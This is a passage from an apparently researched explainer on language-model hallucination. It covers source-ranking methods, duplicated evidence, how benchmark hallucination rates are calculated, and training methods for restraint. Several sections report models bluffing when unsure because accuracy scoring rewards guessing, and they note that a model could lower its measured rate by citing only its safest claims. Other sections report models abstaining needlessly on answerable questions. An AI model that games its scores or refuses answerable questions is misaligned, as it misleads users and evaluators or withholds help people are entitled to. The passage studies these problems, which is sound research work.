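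Suppose the newspaper article has a relevance of 0.8 and newspapers have a reliability of 0.7. Multiplying the two gives the article a score of 0.56. If the council notice has a relevance of 0.65 and official sources have a reliability of 0.9, the notice scores about 0.59. The notice ranks first, but only because the developer set the reliability of official sources at 0.9.

ConflictRAG's ranking looks more objective. A language model scores each document on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. The software then calculates the weight wⱼ of each criterion j from the spread of its scores across m documents:

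Eⱼ = −(1 / ln m) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − Eₖ)

Here pᵢⱼ is document i's share of the total score on criterion j. If every document scores the same on criterion j, Eⱼ is 1 and the criterion gets no weight. Suppose the council notice and the newspaper score 0.9 and 0.6 for authority but are equal on everything else. Authority then gets all the weight, because it is the only criterion on which they differ. The formula doesn't test whether authority predicts which date is right.

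The method matched human choices in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly and 53.4% when the choice was random. That makes it a reasonable default, but it still reflects someone's view of which sources deserve trust.

Models also prefer some kinds of source to others, though nobody explicitly chose these preferences. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting details about invented people, places and organisations, with the details attributed to invented sources. Overall, the models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Most of the models rarely abstained when they had the option, although they had no way to determine which detail was right.

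The researchers write that "there exists no perfect, context-free source hierarchy". The best source can depend on the claim. If a bridge closes, the council should know when it ordered the closure, but a reporter at the barriers may know better when traffic stopped. A system that prefers the council could still give both dates, so that the reader can disagree with its ranking: "The bridge closed on 3 March, according to the council, although a newspaper gives 5 March."

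### Why copies are weak evidence

Suppose three local websites copy the newspaper's date of 5 March without checking it. A search now returns four pages with 5 March and one with 3 March. ConflictScore's ratio for "The bridge closed on 3 March" would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the three websites add no evidence.

Agreement among sources can be much stronger evidence when they report independently than when they copy one another. Suppose the odds that 5 March is the right date start out even, and a source is four times as likely to report that date if it is right as if it is wrong. If three sources report it independently, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If two of them copied the first, the odds are only 4 to 1.

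Models often fail to discount a claim repeated by the same source. When Schuster and colleagues showed models one social media user's claim twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's conflicting claim. Showing the claim once, with two users named as its sources, had a much smaller effect. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people making the claim. Telling them to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore their original ranking of the sources.

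Reworded copies of one document can change a model's answer more often than distinct documents do. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models with evidence against their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. Reworded copies changed 70% to 77% of the answers, while distinct documents changed 63% to 68%. But when distinct documents did change an answer, fewer of them were needed. Asking a model which document influenced it is little help, since Llama 3.1 70B identified the most influential one only 26% of the time.

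The way software divides up a text also affects how much the text influences a model's answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four models the same 160 words from a single document, in the same order, either as one record or as four. Splitting the words into four records raised their influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points.

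Giving models up to five copies of a document, whether identical or paraphrased, barely improved the correctness of their answers either, according to *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026).

Medical researchers face a similar problem because one clinical trial can lead to several papers. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, therefore treats the trial as the unit of evidence and links its papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do the same. In one case, a model started with a paper from a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, then received either a later analysis of the same trial or a paper from a different trial.

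When asked directly, GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all ten attempts. But when asked in a separate conversation to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same happened with two other treatments. In two further cases, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four of five attempts to none. The tests covered only five medical topics, but the results suggest that a model can identify shared origins and still fail to account for them when weighing the evidence.

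The instruction worked because the papers had trial identifiers. News articles and web pages seldom have an equivalent, so software has to estimate whether pages share a source from shared wording, credits and publication dates. Liu, Zhou and Wang prove that text alone can't always settle the question, since the same pages could have come from one source or several. If the three websites give no source for 5 March, the system can report that four pages give that date, but it shouldn't describe them as independent confirmation.

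## How hallucination is measured

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing its formula and the questions asked. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of about 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics. On its own test, it reports 65% for GPT-5 with reasoning, while *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reports 81%. The model had no web search in any of these tests. The figures don't conflict, because each test asks different questions and divides a different count of errors by a different total.

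Some tests ask a model to recall facts without documents, some give it a document to stay within, and others check the citations in its answers. AA-Omniscience, Google's FACTS Grounding and HalluHard are prominent examples:

| Test | What it counts | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Incorrect answers | All answers that are not fully correct, including abstentions |
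| FACTS Grounding score | Answers that address the request and contain no unsupported claim | All answers |
| HalluHard rate for law, research and medicine | Claims with a wrong reference or unsupported content | All the cited claims it checks |
| HalluHard rate for programming | Answers with at least one invented package or function | All answers |

### Three rates from the same answers

The choice of total can reverse which of two models looks better. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asked models 2,104 short factual questions without giving them any tools. GPT-5 answered 55.7% correctly and declined to answer 13.3%, which leaves 31.0% wrong. The smaller GPT-5 mini answered 16.0% correctly and declined 67.6%, which leaves 16.4% wrong. (The wrong answers may include a few that the grader couldn't classify.)

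Anyone could calculate three different "hallucination rates" from these figures:

| Formula | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 31% | 16% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions attempted | 36% | 50% |
| Wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 70% | 20% |

GPT-5 mini gave about half as many wrong answers as GPT-5 because it declined most of the questions, but when it did answer, it was wrong about 50% of the time. A user deciding whether to believe one of its answers needs that figure. A company that advertised the 20% figure would be using the same formula as AA-Omniscience.

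### Recall without documents

AA-Omniscience tests parametric knowledge, so the model has no documents or search tool. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, replaced the original 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000 in version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Jackson and colleagues, who designed the test, instruct the model to answer only if it is confident and tell it that abstaining is better than being wrong.

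Another model then grades each answer. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader would mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

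Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* provides figures from early November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 68 − 46 = 22% of its answers were wrong. The remaining 10% were partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 22/32, or 69%. (The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.)

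For Gemini 4 Carbon, the page gives a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54. If its accuracy is c%, its wrong answers are 11% of the other 100 − c, which gives:

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

Solving this gives an accuracy of about 59%, with about 5% of all answers wrong. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 would give about nine more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, but Carbon is probably safer for a user who will believe whatever the model writes.

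#### When a higher rate doesn't mean more errors

A model can have a much higher hallucination rate than another while giving almost the same number of wrong answers. On the original version of the test, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, one of the lowest at the time. Artificial Analysis later gave Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on that version, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. Haiku 4.5 gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Fable 5.1 gave about 24. Haiku's rate is lower because the wrong answers are divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which was 84 per 100 for Haiku 4.5 and 33 per 100 for Fable 5.1.

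The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes a high hallucination rate as a sign of overconfidence, not ignorance. That is a fair reading, since a model with a high rate usually guesses when it doesn't know. The article gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions, not 88%.

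A very low rate can come from a model that knows little and usually abstains. A tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original version, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score, because a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

Which model is best therefore depends on the measure. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon had the highest net score, but another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a lower hallucination rate (4%), and Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. Argon was not among the top three on net score, so it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

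Carbon missed most of its points for partial answers and abstentions, not errors, though the article also takes its score of 54 as evidence that even the best models are far from reliable at recalling information. The questions are also unusually hard. Jackson and colleagues tried to write questions that only an expert could answer, and when Artificial Analysis made version 1.1, it removed those that had become too easy. These models should give wrong answers less often when users ask about ordinary subjects than they do on the test.

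### Grounding in a supplied document

FACTS Grounding gives a model a document, a request, and an instruction to use only that document. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists 1,719 examples, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The requests are for summaries, rewritten text and answers to questions, in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge the long answers.

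Each judge decides whether the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer.

A model could pass this check by writing almost nothing. In one example, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but the answer gives no reasons. The judges therefore also fail answers that don't address the request, a rule already included in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which introduced the test.

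The score for each judge is:

Score = (answers that are fully grounded and address the request) / (all answers)

The published figure averages the two judges' scores. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because some failed answers are evasive rather than unsupported.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9% and GPT-5 with 69.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 had taken the lead with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). These models are now old.

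Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable either, although the documents and requests are the same. LLM Stats lists a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% on the original test, over 13 points higher than the model's score on the later version. For that version, Cheng and colleagues replaced the original judges and revised the judging instructions, which probably explains much of the drop.

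#### How judge errors limit the score

The new judges still make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers. Their published percentages imply these counts:

| Judge | Rejected, of 68 answers people rated ungrounded | Rejected, of 252 answers people rated grounded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |

People therefore considered more than half of the answers that each judge rejected to be grounded. If the judges made errors at the same rate on a newer model, it would score only about 78% even if people considered all its answers grounded, so GPT-5.2's 76.2% may be close to the highest score the test can give. This ceiling is only an estimate, because the human ratings could contain mistakes and the judges may do better on clearly written answers. But GPT-5.2's score does not mean that about 24% of its answers contained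 an unsupported claim.

A score for whole answers, such as the "perfect" score in the Precise Information Control tests, would look much worse than a score for single claims even if the judges made no mistakes. If every answer had 20 claims, and 24% of answers had one unsupported claim while the rest had none, only 1.2% of claims would be unsupported.

The requests also leave out some of the hardest cases for a facts-only system, because the people who wrote them avoided anything that needed mathematical or logical reasoning, expert knowledge, or a view about what an author meant. A model that handles these documents well could still add unsupported interpretation when a user asks why something happened.

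A model can score poorly here and still do well on another kind of hallucination test. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% here, the second lowest of 15 models, but had the lowest average hallucination rate, 15.5%, on the hardest part of *HalluWorld* (2026), which checks models against a reference model of a world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both with reasoning, had rates of 17.1% and 17.8%.

### Cited answers from web search

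HalluHard tests whether a model's citations support what it writes. It has 950 opening questions about law, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions, each after reading the latest answer, so every conversation has three turns. All the questions include an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, software extracts the claims that have citations and picks up to five from each answer. A judge built on GPT-5 mini then looks for the cited source, reads the full text where necessary, and checks two things: whether the reference is correct, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check is a hallucination:

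Hallucination rate = (claims that fail either check) / (cited claims that the judge can check)

Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and claims that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the reference is correct, but the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time, so the claim is wrong.

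Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for invented packages, functions and installation commands. The rate is the share of answers that contain at least one of these. The overall average combines this rate with the three rates for claims, even though they measure different things.

The table gives the rates without and then with web search, as percentages:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
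|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. Its programming answers got slightly worse with search, as did GPT-5.2's legal answers.

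For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Wrong reference (%) | Unsupported content (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 → 7.0 | 83.9 → 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 → 6.4 | 73.8 → 51.6 |

With search, both models usually cited a real source correctly, but the source often didn't support the claim. A user who only checks that a link opens and looks relevant would miss most of these errors. Some occurred because many research papers are PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDF links from their search results. Claude also cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT-5.2 found more research papers, so Claude's lower hallucination rate may partly reflect its choice of easier-to-read sources.

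#### What the 60% and 30% mean

Except in programming, HalluHard measures whether the cited source supports a claim, so a true claim fails if the source doesn't contain it. Its 60% rate for Claude without search therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the claims were false. AA-Omniscience's rate instead measures agreement with a reference answer.

The measure excludes claims without a citation, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by citing sources only for its safest claims, although that would violate the instruction to cite.

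The hallucination rate per claim can also fall while the number of errors rises. In the legal test, raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its rate from 46.2% to 44.8%, but the number of claims the researchers extracted from its answers rose from 1,184 to 1,454. These figures imply about 547 hallucinated claims at low effort and 651 at high effort.

Unlike tests with single questions, HalluHard can measure how hallucination rates change during a conversation. In the three fields with citations, rates rose as the conversation continued, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn appeared again later. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text the models continue from. In programming, rates fell, perhaps because the questions became narrower.

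The choice of questions also affects the results. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models often abstained when asked about invented artworks and research papers, but tended to guess when asked about real but obscure ones. A test built only from invented names would therefore make the same models look more cautious.

The judge agreed with two human annotators on 97% of references and 88% of decisions about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on about 93% of both. That check covered only ten answers about research, with just over 120 claims. The judge is accurate enough to detect a fall from 84% to 30%, but not to rank models whose rates differ by a few points. The results are from February 2026, and stronger models have since replaced all the leading ones tested.

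### Errors that the scores don't count

These tests could easily pass the misleading Millbrook answer that reports the cracks and corrosion but omits the engineer's uncertainty about the cause. A FACTS Grounding judge might well decide that the answer addresses the question, and its claims would pass HalluHard if the citations were correct.

Testing for omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain. Cheng and colleagues use such lists in another test, FACTS Multimodal, which asks questions about images. People list the essential facts for each question, and a judge checks whether an answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything known. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, 67.7% passed the coverage check and 58.8% passed the contradiction check, but only 46.9% passed both. A test that checked only for contradictions would have passed many incomplete answers.

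Artificial Analysis combines the two requirements in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work. Judges check each document against a list of criteria, and a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

For Millbrook, the list could include "The engineer describes the cause as undetermined." But someone has to write a list for every question, and the list can be incomplete. FACTS Multimodal also requires an answer to cover only at least half of the essential facts, so an answer could leave out the engineer's uncertainty and still pass.

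Misleading selection and order are harder to score. HalluHard checks claims one at a time, so putting the residents' theory last can't affect the score. AA-Omniscience uses short answers such as names, dates and numbers, which leave almost no room for misleading selection or order.

Unmarked inference is different because a judge may catch it. Whether "The bridge closed because of the cracks" passes depends on how strict the judge is, and readers can't tell that from the test's name.

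None of the three tests has a category for clearly labelled inferences. If a model writes "The notice gives no reason, but the cracks were very probably the cause", a lenient judge might pass the claim with or without the label, and a strict judge might fail it either way. A model that carefully separates inference from documented fact could therefore get the same score as one that doesn't.

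## How much usefulness factual restraint costs

Factual restraint can keep correct answers from the user. If the Millbrook system replies that it can't confirm when the bridge closed, the user doesn't get the date, even though it is in the council notice. Restraint can also leave the user without explanation, synthesis and advice. An answer that lists the cracks, the corrosion and the date may be accurate, but a user who asked why the bridge closed still has to work out how they are connected.

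Researchers have measured lost answers far more often than lost interpretation, probably because missing answers are easier to count.

### Stricter filters and better filters

Suppose a model drafts 100 claims, of which 80 are right. Software gives each claim a confidence score and deletes those below a cut-off. With invented figures, the results might be:

| Filter | Right claims left | Wrong claims left |
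|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 |
| Original filter, low cut-off | 70 | 5 |
| Original filter, high cut-off | 50 | 1 |
| More accurate filter | 74 | 1 |

Raising the cut-off removes four more errors, but it also removes 20 right claims, so the developer trades content for accuracy. The more accurate filter improves that trade-off. It leaves one error, as the higher cut-off does, but keeps 24 more right claims because its scores better separate right claims from wrong ones.

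The conformal filter made GPT-4's biographies more accurate but deleted half their claims. Under the "Don't Make It Up" prompt, GPT-5-mini also gained accuracy but lost a lot of content, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 became more faithful with almost no loss of content.

Some trade-off between factual restraint and usefulness will probably always remain. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

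### When an answer is worth the risk

Whether a system should answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. A scoring rule can make this exact. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where the developer chooses t between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

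p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above 0. Multiplying through by (1 − t) turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves:

p > t

If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

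A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a confidence threshold of 50%, the rule behind AA-Omniscience's net score, while a penalty of 9 gives 90%, which might suit questions about drug doses. Abstaining can also do harm, such as when the user has to act at once and would otherwise guess. If abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer still loses 3, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. A model that is 80% confident but right only 60% of the time would answer and lose an average of 0.6 points each time.

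### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Many tests of AI models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. With no penalty for wrong answers, the confidence threshold for answering is also 0, so a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains when unsure, its accuracy is 60%. If it guesses, it can expect 68 right answers and 32 wrong ones, which raises its accuracy to 68%. If the scoring gave one point for each right answer and deducted three for each wrong one, the model would still score 60 by abstaining, but would score 68 − 96 = −28 by guessing.

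Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring is a main reason why models still hallucinate after post-training. They compare models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing. Accuracy scoring also rewards detail that the model can't support. A model that answers "30 September" might get a point, while one that answers "sometime in autumn" gets nothing, even if autumn is right.

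"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that new hallucination tests would not solve the problem, because developers would still train their models to do well on the many popular tests that penalise models for declining to answer. It proposes changing how those tests score uncertain answers.

One objection is that tests aren't the only source of the incentive to bluff. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward models that developers train on those ratings learn the same preference. AI judges make the problem worse. If so, a developer could fix every benchmark and still train a model to bluff. This weakens Kalai and colleagues' case for changing the benchmarks as the main remedy, though it doesn't contradict their account of the incentive.

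*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents Kalai and colleagues' explanation alongside a more pessimistic one from Xu and colleagues. In 2024, Xu and colleagues defined hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and a correct reference function, and proved that no language model can avoid it on every input. By that definition, developers could manage and disclose hallucination but not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors if abstaining didn't count as an error. The two results seem to differ mainly in how they treat abstention, and neither shows how often a useful model has to be wrong.

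A penalty for wrong answers also helps only if a model has usable information about when it is likely to be wrong, and some evidence suggests that models do.

### Information the model doesn't use

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open models to see how the models choose between answering and abstaining. They mixed answerable questions with questions that had no definite answer, questions about passages that didn't contain the answer, and questions that needed several documents, one of which was missing.

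Before the model wrote anything, the researchers compared the scores it gave to possible opening tokens:

margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

A margin of 0 or more means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Margins were usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81 (guessing gives 0.5). The models therefore had some information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

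To find the parts of the model responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates toward open and, separately, toward closed. The components whose gates did not move as pushed, typically about 5%, were the ones that mattered for the decision.

Components in the earlier layers built up a tendency to answer. Others in later layers pushed towards abstention, but often too weakly to reverse it. Even multiplying the later components' output by 1,000 hardly changed the rate of unsupported answers.

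Requiring a higher margin before these models answer would make them more cautious, but they would also refuse more answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues instead trained a small neural network to decide, from the activity of the important components, whether the model should answer. Its decisions were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the margin, and it cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The method also worked on new tests and on larger models of 27 to 35 billion parameters.

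The study explains how a model comes to answer when it shouldn't, but not what in its training caused this. The questions it tested either had no answer or lacked the information needed to find one. The same components may not detect a different problem, such as a birthday the model has only half learned.

### Rewarding answers without errors

Developers can also change what training rewards. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained two small reasoning models with a reward based on retrieved documents:

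1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. For each answer, software retrieves up to eight relevant passages from web pages collected in advance.
3. A larger model compares the answer with the passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none.
4. Training makes answers more likely if their reward was above the group's average and less likely if it was below.

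The size of each adjustment depends on this score:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers have no contradictions, they each score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. A model trained on this reward alone could learn to abstain from everything. The researchers therefore also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour:

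average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The number β sets the strength of that penalty. The penalty helps the model keep giving the correct answers it already gave, while the reward makes wrong answers less likely.

For the larger model, Qwen3-8B, training cut the share of wrong claims in long answers by 39.3%. The number of correct claims stayed nearly the same, so the model didn't reduce its errors just by writing less. On two sets of short questions, it gave 44.4% and 21.7% fewer wrong answers because it abstained more often. When told to make its best guess, it was about as accurate as before, so training hadn't erased knowledge from the model.

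An alternative reward, based on the share of claims that are correct, lowered scores on a test of general helpfulness by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. Under the alternative, an answer with 19 correct claims and one wrong one earns 0.95 instead of 0. Chen and colleagues argue that this partial credit lets a model raise its reward by changing its style.

The relative reductions are safer to use than the error rates, because the researchers give Qwen3-8B's original error rate for long answers as 76.2% in one place and 61.9% in another. They stopped training if the model's score on any test of its other abilities fell by more than 10%, which helps explain why the model kept those abilities.

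The reward doesn't enforce a facts-only rule, because it depends on whether a claim is contradicted, not whether it is supported. "Lorries caused the cracks" could earn the full reward, since the engineer's report leaves the cause open and the other Millbrook documents don't rule lorries out.

### Letting the user set the level

Users need different amounts of restraint. Someone looking for ideas may accept a few mistakes that would be dangerous in medical advice. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to give information at a confidence level stated in the prompt, such as 90%. They counted an answer as successful if at least that share of its facts was correct according to Wikipedia.

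To create the training examples, the model wrote a biography without an accuracy target. GPT-4 split it into separate facts, and the original model estimated the probability that each was true. Software then deleted facts one by one, starting with the least certain, until the share of correct facts reached the target. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a new biography, keeping the original wording where it could. Training on examples made for different targets taught the model which details to drop at each level.

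The table gives the percentage of biographies that met each target, in a test on 183 people the model hadn't seen in this training:

| Target for correct facts | No number in prompt | Number in prompt, no training | Number in prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9 | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 3.8 | 12.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.6 |

Asking the untrained model for a higher level of confidence didn't help. Training helped, but the model still missed each target more than three-quarters of the time.

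In the last column, a user who wanted at least 90% of the facts to be right would have done better to ask for 100%, since a biography with no errors also meets the 90% target. The trained model had learned to respond to the requested percentage, but its output didn't match that percentage.

At the same level of accuracy, the trained model's biographies contained more facts than those from prompting alone, though Gong and colleagues describe the gap as not large. A biography with only one fact could meet the 100% target, so the success rate doesn't measure how much a reader would learn.

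The paper describes frontier models as failing to follow such requests, but these results come from Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Current models may follow a requested level much better, with or without special training.

### One needless refusal in ten

The value of a cautious instruction depends partly on how many of the user's questions have answers. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older GPT models on 50 questions. Ten had an answer in the supplied text. For the other 40, the right response was to abstain because the text lacked the answer or contained conflicting ones.

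Hintsanen compared an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient with a software gate that could block an answer. The gate used three scores between 0 and 1: A for how often repeated answers agreed, P for how well the answer survived a rewording of the question, and C for how many of its words appeared in the supplied text. It blocked the answer if this total was above 0.55:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

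The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

| Method | Answered when it should have abstained, of 40 | Abstained needlessly, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19 | 0 |
| Instruction | 0 | 1 |
| Gate | 10 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

The gate did worst when sources conflicted. The model often chose one source and consistently repeated its answer, which scored well on all three measures.

In this test, the instruction prevented 19 bad answers and blocked one right one. But most people mainly ask an assistant questions it can answer. If 95 of 100 questions were answerable and the same rates applied, the instruction would block about 9.5 right answers and prevent 2.4 bad ones. It would be worth using only if a bad answer did more than four times as much harm as a right answer did good.

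That calculation depends on the 10% rate of needless abstention, which comes from one question out of ten, so the true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. The study also treats abstaining as the only right response when sources conflict, although a user would usually be better off with both claims. Ten of the 19 bad answers in the first row were to questions with conflicting sources.

### Short answers can contain more errors

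A facts-only answer is often short, but shortening an answer doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT. The aim was to make its answers more concise and less flattering, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*

Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes the safety results that OpenAI published with the update. On HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, the average answer fell from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, or about 12%, and the length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2. The new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though it still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart, so the size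 of the increase is unclear.

The shorter answers may not have caused the extra errors, since the update also changed the model's tone. With an earlier update, errors fell. The Decoder reports that the version of GPT-5.6 Sol released in ChatGPT in August cut unnecessary detail. Its answers were 68% less likely to contain a factual error than those of GPT-5.5 Instant in OpenAI's test on financial, medical and legal questions. These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length either.

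Careful wording is often longer. "The bridge closed because of the cracks" has seven words. "According to the council notice, the bridge closed after an inspection found cracks, but the notice gives no reason" has 19. A developer who asked only for shorter answers could get more sentences like the first.

### What a ban on synthesis would remove

Leaving out interpretation makes answers to medical questions less useful, because the answer may depend on dozens of studies that disagree. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can combine such evidence. They used 268 questions from recent Cochrane reviews, in which experts assess all the relevant studies and write a conclusion.

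The researchers gave the systems web search but blocked the Cochrane reviews and anything published after them, so that the systems couldn't just copy the conclusion. Software split each answer into separate facts and compared them with the review:

Precision = (share of facts the review supports) × (1 − share the review contradicts)

Recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the answer covers

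If a review supported six of an answer's ten facts and contradicted one, the precision would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

In the main test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research did best, with an F1 of 0.337. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411. A true statement that isn't in the review also lowers precision, so these scores don't mean that most of the facts were false. The facts were also hard to judge, and two doctors agreed on only 69% of the precision labels. Still, depending on the system, 45% to 84% of the conclusions in the main test contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

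The system made mistakes in combining evidence more often than in finding it. Of the 20 records that the researchers examined closely, 18 contained a synthesis mistake, such as treating "very uncertain" evidence as more certain or inventing the size of an effect. Six had problems with finding or choosing sources.

Jung and colleagues did not test a ban on synthesis, but their results suggest that how much usefulness a ban would sacrifice depends on whether an expert has already done the synthesis. When they submitted the reviews' own conclusions as answers, the F1 score was 0.95. Among consumer tools that could access the reviews but wrote their own conclusions, OpenEvidence, a medical assistant, scored 0.522 and Google's AI Overviews scored 0.384. A system that found the right review and quoted it would have served the user better than these tools did.

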